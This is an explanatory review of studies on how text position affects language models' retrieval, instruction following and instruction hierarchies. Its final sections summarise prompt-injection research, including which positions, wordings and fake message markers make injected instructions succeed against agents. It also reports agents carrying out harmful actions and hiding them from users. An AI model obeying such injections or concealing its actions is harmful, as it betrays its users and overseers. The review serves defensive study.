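A model with small gaps in finding facts can still have large ones on other tasks. In a separate multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues put every correct answer under the same letter and measured how accuracy changed with the letter used. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The pattern also differed from the one for finding facts, with models generally doing best when the correct option came first.

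These results do not show what happens in prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If each document had 200 tokens (a figure assumed for illustration), twenty would make a prompt of about 4,000. That is 2% of a 200,000-token window, a smaller share than any that Veseli and colleagues tested and far below the 50% at which primacy began to collapse. A longer prompt also contains more passages that resemble the right one. Testing every position in a full window is expensive, which may be why few researchers do it. Veseli and colleagues put the cost of running all their experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, which has a 128,000-token window, at about $10,000.

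### When several passages compete

Primacy can be much stronger when the distractors look like plausible answers. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, studied models that answer questions about a picture with the help of Wikipedia passages. Someone might show the model a railway station and ask which company runs it. Each prompt contained ten passages: one with the answer and nine that a strong search system had ranked highly. The prompts for a given question were identical except for the place of the answer passage. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of about 500 questions, InfoSeek and E-VQA, with gaps calculated before rounding:

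| Model | Questions | Answer first | Answer last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 45.2 | 28.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | E-VQA | 63.2 | 36.8 | 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | InfoSeek | 40.1 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | E-VQA | 59.1 | 35.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | InfoSeek | 51.6 | 35.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | E-VQA | 65.6 | 47.4 | 18.2 |

In five of the six rows, accuracy did not recover when the answer was towards the end, even with twenty passages. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on E-VQA, which did slightly better with the answer last than in the middle. Scale only partly reduced the gap, which on InfoSeek was 14.5 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 16.5 for 7 billion and 10.5 for 32 billion.

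The picture did not cause the gap. When Liu, Gu and colleagues removed only the picture, the gap grew in all three of their comparisons, though only one increase was clearly larger than chance would explain.

When the answer passage came first, about 30% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on InfoSeek appeared in a distractor but not in the answer passage. When it came last, nearly 57% did. The model usually took these answers from the first or second distractor. It could favour the first passage because of its position or because it was the most similar to the question, since the search system had ranked the passages by similarity. To separate the two explanations, the researchers kept the answer passage last and reversed the order of the distractors. The model then took 73 wrong answers from the first passage, now the least similar of the nine, and only 7 from the most similar one, which is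 strong evidence that position explains the preference.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered more accurately with one correct passage at the front than with two further back. On 240 questions that each had two passages containing the answer, it was right 50.8% of the time when one passage came first and the other was left out. Adding the second passage in last place raised accuracy only to 53.8%, a difference that could be chance. With the two passages in fifth and last place, accuracy was 41.7%.

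The first passage is the position that matters here, but a system message and normally the picture come before it in the prompt. The attention sink on the first token therefore can't explain the result by itself. Liu, Gu and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, but they suspect that training examples too often have the answer in a single passage or in the top one.

Google's Gemma 4 also favours the first of two competing texts, at least in very short prompts. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave the small Gemma 4-e4b two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The question had no correct answer, so the test measures which source the model prefers, not whether it can find a fact.

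Models often prefer one word to another regardless of the documents. Fitch therefore ran each pair of words in four versions, which covered both orders of the documents and both ways of assigning the words to them. Let $e$ be the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "Waterfall" rather than "Agile". If "Waterfall" comes second in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3, the effect of position is

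$$\frac{e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4}{4}$$

A general preference for "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four terms and cancels out. A negative result means primacy.

Fitch tested 13 pairs of words with ten combinations of headings and wording, which changed how the documents were presented but not how they disagreed. The average effect was negative in all ten combinations, ranging from −0.17 to −0.88. Moving a document from second to first place multiplied the odds that the model would choose its word by about 1.4 in the weakest case and about 5.9 in the strongest.

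The documents' stated status mattered more than their order. In the comparison that Fitch considers cleanest, one document was presented as an older official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Being in the update multiplied a word's odds by about 8, while coming first multiplied them by about 1.7. These figures come from one small model, two-document prompts and project-management vocabulary, so the ratio may not hold in other settings. The fivefold variation within Gemma is more useful, as a warning that no single number can describe the model's primacy.

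### Different models, different directions

Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared two models of similar size in five languages. They used 2,000 questions per language and put the relevant passage first, in the middle or last among up to 14 others chosen at random. Another language model judged the answers. These are the accuracies, in percent, for prompts that gave no hint about which passage was relevant:

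| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: first | Middle | Last | Llama-3-8B: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| German | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 65.6 |

Llama-3-8B was most accurate in every language when the relevant passage came first, and its accuracy fell steadily as the passage moved towards the end. Qwen2.5-7B, which Menschikov and colleagues describe as favouring late text, showed only a faint preference for it in these plain prompts. The last position was more than a point better than the first only in Hindi, and in Vietnamese the first was better. The preference is somewhat clearer when the average also includes prompts that labelled each passage with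 a relevance score.

Labelling the right passage as relevant and all others as irrelevant lowered Llama's average accuracy across German, Hindi and Vietnamese from 68.7% to 61.9%, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. Telling a model which passage to read therefore does not appear to be a reliable way to correct positional bias.

Menschikov and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the model, because the two models differ more consistently than the five languages do. Language may still affect the size of the bias. Llama scored higher at the first position than at the last, by 2.1 points in English and 8.5 in Hindi. But this gap may reflect how hard the questions were. The English questions came from one dataset, the Russian from another and the rest from a third, and a model that answers 95% of questions correctly has little room to show a bias.

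Even a model's family does not reliably predict whether it favours early or late text. Llama-2-7B favoured late text on the questions of Liu, Lin and colleagues, while Llama-3-8B favours early text here. Qwen2.5-7B has almost no preference here, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the two other image-reading models all favoured early text, by 5 to 7 points, when Liu, Gu and colleagues gave them text-only questions from the 2023 test. The choice of distractors could account for some of this. With random distractors, only one passage seems to answer the question, so position should matter little if the model can recognise that passage. With plausible distractors, a model that uses the first passage that seems good enough will do best when the right one comes first. However, plausible distractors cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-7B was also tested with them and did best with the answer at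 the end.

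## How following an instruction depends on where it stands

A model can find an instruction and still not follow it. Suppose a system message contains an instruction to reply only in French. The model has to recognise this as an instruction rather than as text to summarise. It then has to keep following it in every reply, even though later messages don't mention French. If the user asks for English, the model also has to decide which request takes priority. Retrieval tests involve little of this, because the model only has to retrieve a fact once. Position may help at one step and hurt at another, since an opening instruction is easy to recognise but ends up furthest from the latest reply in a long conversation. These steps can fail even when every instruction comes from someone the model should obey.

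### One instruction for a long exam

Gavin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LongIns*, tested how far an instruction's effect reaches. They joined questions and answers into exam papers of 256 to 16,384 tokens, made about a tenth of the answers wrong, and asked models to list the numbers of the wrong ones. In one version, the task description appeared once, at the start of the paper. In another, it appeared before every question. The score is F1, which reaches 100 only if the model lists every wrong answer and no right ones. These are some of the results for models of that time:

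| Model | Instruction | 256 tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Once | 70.9 | 60.6 | 52.9 | 31.5 |
| | Repeated | 74.9 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Once | 69.6 | 64.2 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| | Repeated | 71.6 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Once | 54.6 | 41.7 | 26.3 | 12.2 |
| | Repeated | 53.0 | 40.2 | 26.6 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Once | 45.7 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
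| | Repeated | 67.7 | 57.0 | 46.8 | 37.3 |

Gavin and colleagues conclude that most models are sensitive to the distance between an instruction and the text it applies to. GPT-4o fits this well, since repeating the instruction raised its score by 4 points on the shortest papers and 23 on the longest. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained almost nothing at any length. DeepSeek-Chat gained 22 points on papers of 256 tokens, where no question was far from the instruction, so repetition must also help in another way, perhaps by marking where each question begins.

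Distance also can't explain the whole decline. GPT-4o lost 21 points between the shortest and longest papers even when the instruction came before every question. The longest papers had about 230 questions and the shortest three or four, so the task also became harder. Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. For six other models, the scores in a third version with mixed tasks match the single-instruction scores to the second decimal at every length, which looks like a copying mistake.

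### System messages in long conversations

A system message is given once, at the start, but is meant to apply to the whole conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message. One might be told to answer in French and the other to sound joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the latest message to it with a test question and scored its answer with a short program, such as one that estimated how likely the answer was to be French.

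Over 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually stopped following its system message. It also began to follow the other copy's system message, which it could only have picked up from that copy's replies. The researchers repeated the test with the other copy's system message left empty and concluded that the message had not caused the drift.

The researchers suspected that attention to the system message was fading. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they added up the weights that one attention head gave to the system message's tokens in 12 conversations. The total stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the growing text were simply diluting attention, the share would also fall smoothly within each reply. With perfectly even attention, for example, a 100-token system message would receive 20% of the weight at token 500 and 5% at token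 2,000.

The proposed explanation for the steps is geometric. If the vectors of the system message all point in similar directions, and attention preserves those directions, then in a simplified transformer everything the model writes stays close to them. The vectors of user text point in other directions, so user text makes the context more varied and the system message a smaller part of it. However, the proof treats user text as random vectors, which only crudely approximate a conversation.

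The attention measurement is suggestive at best. It comes from a single head in a smaller model than the one Li, Liu and colleagues tested for drift, and the sum starts at the first token, so it may include an attention sink that carries little content. They say only that the two declines occur together.

They did change the attention weights directly in the larger model. If the system message receives a share $\pi$ of a head's attention, their method raises it to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With $k=0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its system message better after this change. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, the method worked at least as well as repeating the system message before user messages, although repetition did better late in the conversation. More attention to an instruction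 therefore makes a model more likely to follow it, even if the drift had another cause, such as imitation of the recent conversation.

Drift also occurs in models released after 2023. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several later tests. SEQUOR (2026) is the most useful here because one version has only a single requirement. Compliance with it fell by more than 11% over 50 turns. Replacing the requirement halfway through restored compliance to its initial level, but compliance then fell faster. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which up to six requirements accumulated over 20 turns, repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Placing an instruction at the start of a long conversation does not keep it effective throughout, but repeating it near the end often helps.

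### Hundreds of instructions at once

Primacy is easier to find in long lists. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models for a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, with one instruction per word. Their benchmark, IFScale, measures primacy as a ratio:

$$\text{primacy ratio}=\frac{\text{error rate in the last third of the list}}{\text{error rate in the first third}}$$

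The ratio was close to 1 for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 instructions, and was mostly between 1.0 and 1.5 for lists of more than 300. Jaroslawicz and colleagues infer that models favour early instructions most when the list starts to become difficult to follow, and that errors are spread more evenly across the list once it is too long for the model to handle.

The rise is good evidence of primacy, but the later fall may be partly an effect of dividing one error rate by another. Take these invented figures:

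| Instructions | Errors, first third | Errors, last third | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 points |
| 500 | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 points |

The ratio falls by more than half while the disadvantage of coming late in the list more than doubles. A model that already breaks 90% of the early instructions can't have a ratio above 1.11, and the weakest models in the test had error rates of about 90%. Jaroslawicz and colleagues infer from the ratio that putting important instructions first helps less in extremely long lists, but for these reasons that advice is less certain than the peak itself.

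They also suggest that the peak reflects a limitation of the architecture, because nearly all the models have it. But the peak could equally arise because models work through the list from the top and finish their reports before reaching the end. At 500 instructions, OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so to follow them all it would have had to take about every third word from the list.

In shorter lists, models do not consistently favour early or late instructions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no stable relation between position and compliance in lists of up to ten instructions, which agrees with the low ratios for IFScale's shortest lists. Kutomanov describes a study with lists of 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 favoured early words, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Llama-3-8B favoured late ones.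 The order of difficulty also matters. According to Kutomanov's summary, models in a study of permuted constraints did best when the hardest came first, and *Order Matters* (2025) investigated this effect systematically. A list that starts with its easy items could therefore give a misleading measure of the effect of position.

Newer models can follow far more instructions than the number at which IFScale found that primacy peaked. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, reran the test in May 2026 and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models included all 500 words, so the company lengthened the lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss instructions at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000, whereas GPT-5.5 still followed 99% at 5,000. Arize did not break the errors down by position, but a model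 that makes no errors at 200 instructions has no primacy there, so any peak must now come at much longer lists. Including a word is also about the simplest possible instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160 and put them in either the system message or the user message. Kutomanov reports that almost no answer obeyed every rule once there were 80, and that which message worked better varied by model.

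### Training a model to rank its instructions

The system message comes first, and developers also train models to give it priority. Wallace and colleagues proposed this training in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy", which ranks system messages first, then user messages, then tool output. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that a model without such training treats all these sources alike.

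In the simplest form of the training, the developer adjusts the model to make the desired reply to each example conversation more likely. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used examples in which the user's text could be either an instruction or material to work on. In one, the system message asks the model to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. More recent work uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that respect the ranking.

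A model can get such examples right without learning anything about roles. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on conversations modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then tested it with a system message that set restrictions and a sentence that lifted them. That sentence has no authority in the user's message, but in the system message it comes from the developer, so the model could reasonably obey it. Before the training, the model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterward, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made it less sensitive to who was speaking.

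They next trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 of their ambiguous examples. The model recognised instructions by the type of task, and its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected much of this but revealed another shortcut. When general statements, such as a sentence telling the model that it is an AI assistant, came before the main instruction, the model often followed a competing request in the user's text instead. The same statements did much less harm when they came after the main instruction. On a simple password-checking task, adding the first few statements before the instruction cut performance from 100% to below 50%.

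The added statements have a meaning of their own, so Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of position alone. In one experiment, they inserted empty tokens before the main instruction. In another, they kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers used to compute the model's positional encoding, as if the main instruction came later. In both, the model treated the system message less as an instruction as the distance from the start grew. It had learned to prioritize whatever came first, regardless of role.

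The experiment shows that early instructions have a real advantage, and that it came from the training data. Every system message in that data began with its main instruction, so the main instruction was always both near the start and in the system message. Training on examples with filler in front reduced the effect. Wang and colleagues guess that attention sinks make the first tokens easy for a model to pick out, but they did not test this.

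### Swapping the order of two instructions

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separate position from role on a much larger scale, using 14 open models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They wrote 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions. For example, the operator might ask for field names in one style of capitalization and the user for another. The instructions could come from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool or a note saved from an earlier session, and each source carried each instruction equally often. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. They ran the Qwen models with extended reasoning on and off, which brought the study to 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies in total.

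The table shows how often models followed the earlier of two conflicting instructions, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of them. The ranges cover the configurations in each family.

| Conflict | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's line and saved note, in one message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| The same two lines, in separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| User, tool and saved note, in separate messages | 11–31 | 19–40 | 42–49 |
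| Operator's line in the system message, against any later message | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models usually followed the first in every configuration. When the instructions were in separate messages, the Qwen models usually followed the later one, and gpt-oss was split almost evenly. Qwen 3 followed the later instruction 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both instructions came before the task, perhaps because an instruction that comes after a task reads as a correction to it.

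Comparing the last two rows gives a first idea of what role adds beyond position, since the winning instruction came first in both. In gpt-oss, the operator's line did 21 to 27 points better than an early instruction from another source. OpenAI trained these models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. The operator's line was in the developer message. In Qwen 3, the operator's line did worse than other early instructions. Including replies in which the model took no action shrinks the gpt-oss advantage. With those replies included, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator's line 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%, against about 30% for the largest Qwen 3.5.

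In a cleaner test, Laddha and colleagues kept the operator's words the same and varied only their role and position. The words appeared either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message with a label naming the operator, and either before or after the competing instruction. When the operator's instruction came last, the gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of conflicts with the real role and 54 to 63% with only the label, so role matters a great deal in these models even when position is fixed. Position also has an effect of its own, since moving the developer message from first to last raised its success rate by 12 to 20 points. The same move raised the system message's success rate by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3, but even then the model followed the operator's instruction in a majority of conflicts in only 3 of 10 configurations. Qwen 3.5 does not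 accept a system message that comes late.

When the operator's line came first, putting it in the real system message sometimes made the models less likely to follow it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, they followed the line less often in the system message than as labelled text in a user message, by 6 to 49 points, in all 26 configurations. The software for these models also writes descriptions of the available tools into the system or developer message, which places the operator's line next to a block of technical text. Laddha and colleagues can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of that text, but the drop did not appear in any configuration when the task was to format a text, which offered no task tools.

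An instruction's wording can also matter more than its role. Laddha and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues in which a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. Explicit priorities work better in some models. When every instruction had a number and the lowest number was supposed to take priority, the largest Qwen 3.5 followed the rule in 76% of decided replies without extended reasoning and 95% with it.

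The clearest remaining advantage for early instructions occurs within a single message, and the causal mask is unlikely to explain it. Splitting the message in two adds only a few tokens and keeps the instructions in the same order and at nearly the same distance from the end, yet the first instruction's share of wins fell by 20 to 61 points. The models must be responding to the boundary. They may have learned from conversations that a new message revises the previous one, while a second line in the same message does not, but Laddha and colleagues did not test this. Most of their instructions were single lines written by a language model, and no one has repeated the comparison between one message and two on the commercial models that most people use.

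## Where injected instructions work best in question answering and agents

An injected instruction usually arrives in a search result, an email or a file, which the model should read without obeying. How well it works depends on its position in that text, what follows the text in the prompt and, for agents, when the model reads it.

### A second question in the search results

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They gave each model a user's question and a passage that stood for a web search result. They hid a second question in the passage, which contained the answers to both. The hidden question was harmless, so safety training did not affect the result, and the test shows whether a model can tell the user's question from one in the data.

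The researchers tested eight models, including Alpaca-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The user's question came first, followed by the passage between two tags. A system message told the model to ignore any instructions between the tags.

Let $A_0$ be the model's accuracy on the user's question without an injection, $A_u$ its accuracy on the same question with one, and $A_i$ its accuracy on the injected question. The two measures are

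$$\text{performance drop rate}=\frac{A_0-A_u}{A_0}\qquad\text{instruction discrimination rate}=\frac{A_u}{A_u+A_i}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on the original questions is 0.80 without an attack and 0.50 with one, and its accuracy on the injected questions is 0.30. Its drop rate is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.80, or 0.375, and its discrimination rate is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.30), or 0.625. If its accuracies under attack were 0.05 on the original questions and 0.03 on the injected ones, the discrimination rate would still be 0.625, but the drop rate would be about 0.94. The discrimination rate means little without the drop rate. It can also hide replies that answer both questions, which human judges often saw from Claude-2 and Zephyr-7B.

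On one dataset, the researchers placed the injected question at the start, middle or end of the passage. For the five less robust models, the damage grew steadily as the injection moved from start to end. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and Vicuna-33B were less sensitive to position but still did clearly worse with the injection at the end.

In this layout, the injected question at the end of the passage was almost the last text in the prompt. Li, Peng and colleagues suspected that the weaker models were responding to the latest text, so they also tried putting the user's question below the search results. Most models then resisted the injection better, though GPT-3.5-Turbo did not. This supports recency, since the user's question also gained from coming last. But the model now also processed the passage before the user's question, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position.

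### Harmful instructions in documents

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) used instructions closer to what an attacker might want, such as telling the model to recommend fake antivirus software. Its benchmark, BIPIA, covers 25 models and five tasks, and places each instruction at the beginning, middle and end of the outside text. In a comparison of positions on four models, instructions worked best at the end, second best at the beginning and worst in the middle.

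Yi and colleagues suggest that most training examples have their instruction at the end, so models learn to expect it there. They did not examine the training data. Their prompt layouts offer another clue. In the tasks that ask about emails, web pages or tables, the user's question comes after the document. In the summary task, no further instruction from the user follows it. These are the attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three positions:

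| Model | Emails | Web pages | Tables | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.2 | 27.9 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.3 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 36.6 |
| Average of 25 models | 7.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 19.7 |

Attacks succeeded most often on summarization tasks, and Yi and colleagues think this may be because summarization prompts don't end with a question. That would fit the earlier test's result from moving the user's question. But the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a summary has no single right answer, so it may be easier for a model to include extra material.

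*LongPIBench* also found that injections work better at the end of a document than at the beginning, though the end of the document isn't always the end of the prompt.

Injections at the end can also succeed more often for reasons other than position. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that draft compliance documents and found that injections succeeded 73.2% of the time when appended to the prompt and 57.0% when embedded in the source document. The appended text came later, but it was also outside the document, so a model might have followed it more often because it looked like part of the request. The 16-point difference therefore can't be attributed to position.

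### When an agent reads the injection

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a calendar or a file reader, and reading what they return. For an agent, "early" can also mean early in the series of tool calls. An injection cannot work if it is in a source the agent never opens.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out which tool calls each task in *AgentDojo* required and placed injections in the data those calls would return. The benchmark has 97 tasks, such as managing email or paying bills, and 629 combinations of a task with an attacker's goal. The attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents of the time. The injections were at varied positions in the context, so this overall figure doesn't show which position works best.

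Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the tool call that delivered the injection. He used 20 office tasks and two models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack counted as successful only if the agent passed the attacker's target, such as an email address, to a tool. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Tool call with the injection | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Successes | Success in all runs | Success in runs that reached it |
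|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The drop from 60% to 20% comes mostly from agents that finished before they reached the injection. In one task, the user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent answered after checking the calendar, without opening the contact list that held the injection. Every task had a planned sequence of three tool calls, so an agent made a fourth or fifth call only if it went beyond the plan. The zeros in the last two rows are therefore very weak evidence about long tasks.

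Among the runs that reached the injection, the attack's success rate still fell from 67% at the first call to 29% at the third. With so few runs, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. In one of the two successes at the third position, the agent had called that tool first. The tasks also differ from row to row, because only some kept the agent working long enough to reach a later tool. In the four tasks about files, where the agent usually had to find a document before opening it, the attack succeeded twice at the first call and three times at the second.

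If the decline is real, recency is an unlikely cause. The injection was always at the end of a tool's result, so it was the newest text whenever the agent chose its next step, but the amount the agent had read beforehand changed. Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier calls give the agent a clearer idea of its task, which makes the injection look irrelevant. One could test this by putting harmless text of the same length before the first tool call.

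Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection at any depth. When the injection was in the first call, it used no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so only the other 11 tested its resistance. A model that followed injections 20% of the time would follow none in 11 runs about 9% of the time.

Wording made as large a difference as the move from the first call to the third. With the injection fixed at the first call, GPT-4o-mini followed a plainly worded request in 5 of 20 runs and a request that assigned it a new role in 15 of 20. Rashidi reports no significant effect of wording, but he compared each style only with the authoritative wording of his main test, which succeeded 12 times. When the plain and role-assigning styles are compared directly, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 0.4% of the time, or roughly 2% after allowing for the six possible pairs of styles.

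Two other studies disagree about whether the timing of an injection matters. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often when the agent encounters them at an earlier step. This may be only because the agent then has more steps left in which to act on them. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that success varied little with the order in which the agent read its sources, across 24 orders and 1,440 tests. It tested depth on a much larger scale than Rashidi's 100 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, but covered only one kind of work.

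The same two studies found similar effects of position within a source. In *ToolHazard*, injections succeeded more often in later fields of a tool's result than in earlier ones. In *Where You Inject Matters*, injections at the end of a source were often more effective, although the pattern depended on the model and the agent. An attacker might therefore do best by placing an injection at the end of a source that the agent reads at the beginning of its task.

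The kind of source can also matter. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all successful injections against LLaMA 4 Maverick on a mock networking site came from the "About" section of a profile. That section differs from the rest of the page in both content and position, so the result doesn't show that order has an effect.

### Evidence for the start and the middle

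The start of a file can be the best place for an injection. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) tested this with the README, the file that introduces a software project, in ten projects. One version of the injection was a plain line of text. The other imitated the markers that a model's software uses to separate messages. The table shows how often the agent complied:

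| Injection | Beginning of file | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Imitation of message markers | 6% | 7% | 20% |

The agents reached the injection in about 75 to 86% of runs at every position, so unread files don't explain the pattern. According to the study, an agent that reaches a plain instruction late has already read enough to treat the file as documentation. The imitation markers make the agent mistake the text that follows them for a system message.

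These results resemble what Laddha and colleagues found with openly conflicting instructions. The models they tested usually followed the earlier of two instructions in the same message, but when the instructions were in separate messages, the Qwen models usually followed the later one. A plain line in a README is part of the surrounding text, while a convincing imitation of a message boundary could make the last line look like a new message. This explanation is speculative, and the low rates for plain lines could be based on few successes. The reversal is still a good reason not to recommend one position for every kind of injection.

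Injections sometimes work better in the middle of a document than before or after it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that use a document to plant something in an agent's memory, on agents with a defence intended to help them separate untrusted text from instructions. With Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, attacks meant to change the model's behaviour succeeded 6% of the time when the injection came before the document and 3% when it came after. They succeeded 61% of the time when it was a quarter of the way into the document and 53% when it was three quarters of the way in. Attacks aimed at the agent's actions showed the same pattern at lower rates.

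This is the reverse of the U-shaped curve that retrieval tests often produce. Text added at the start or end of a document may be easier to recognise as foreign than text between two ordinary paragraphs, and the defence may have made that difference matter more. Since the attacks were adapted to the defence, the rates don't show where an injection would work best without it.

### An instruction to copy the context

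Attacks that expose private documents also suggest an advantage for the start. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that search a private collection and put the results into the prompt. The attacker is a user who asks the model to copy out the search results. One test placed this request in each of the 15 gaps between 16 pieces of retrieved text. The request told Mistral-7B to copy the text before the request and then the text after it.

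The model copied more text when the request was near the start or end of the prompt, and the least when it was somewhat past the middle. Qi and colleagues connect this to models' difficulty with information in the middle of a prompt. In a separate comparison, however, they found that the model copied text more easily when the text came after the request than before it. A request near the start has almost all the text after it, which could explain why placing it there exposed more text.

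The text that follows the request can't fully explain the U shape, because the amount copied would then keep falling towards the end. The measurement may explain the rest. Qi and colleagues counted contiguous matching characters. If this means the longest unbroken match, a request in the middle is at a disadvantage because it splits the text into two shorter parts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model copies 60% of the text after the request and 30% of the text before it, each as one unbroken run, and that only the longer run counts:

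| Request comes after piece | Copied from before | Copied from after | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 pieces | 9.0 pieces | 9.0 pieces |
| 8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 |

This produces a U-shaped curve that is higher at the start and lowest to the right of the centre, like the measured one, even though the model in the example follows the request equally well at every position. A test of whether position affects compliance would have to keep the same amount of text before and after the request and add irrelevant material outside that text. Qi and colleagues also describe the placement as a simplification, because the systems they studied put the user's text after the search results.

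*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that some models refuse a user's harmful request less often when it comes first in a long prompt. This is a jailbreak rather than an injection because the request comes from the user, so it is little evidence of whether a model would obey an instruction that someone else put at the start of a document.

### Position compared with the model

A public competition in 2026 shows how much attack success can vary when attackers cannot choose where their instructions appear. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Each scenario gave the attacker one fixed place to write, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this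 from the user in its final reply.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so these rates partly reflect where they spent their effort. To compare the models more directly, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others, though four models that could not read images received only 2,449 of them. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. Each attack's text and position stayed the same, so neither can explain this difference.

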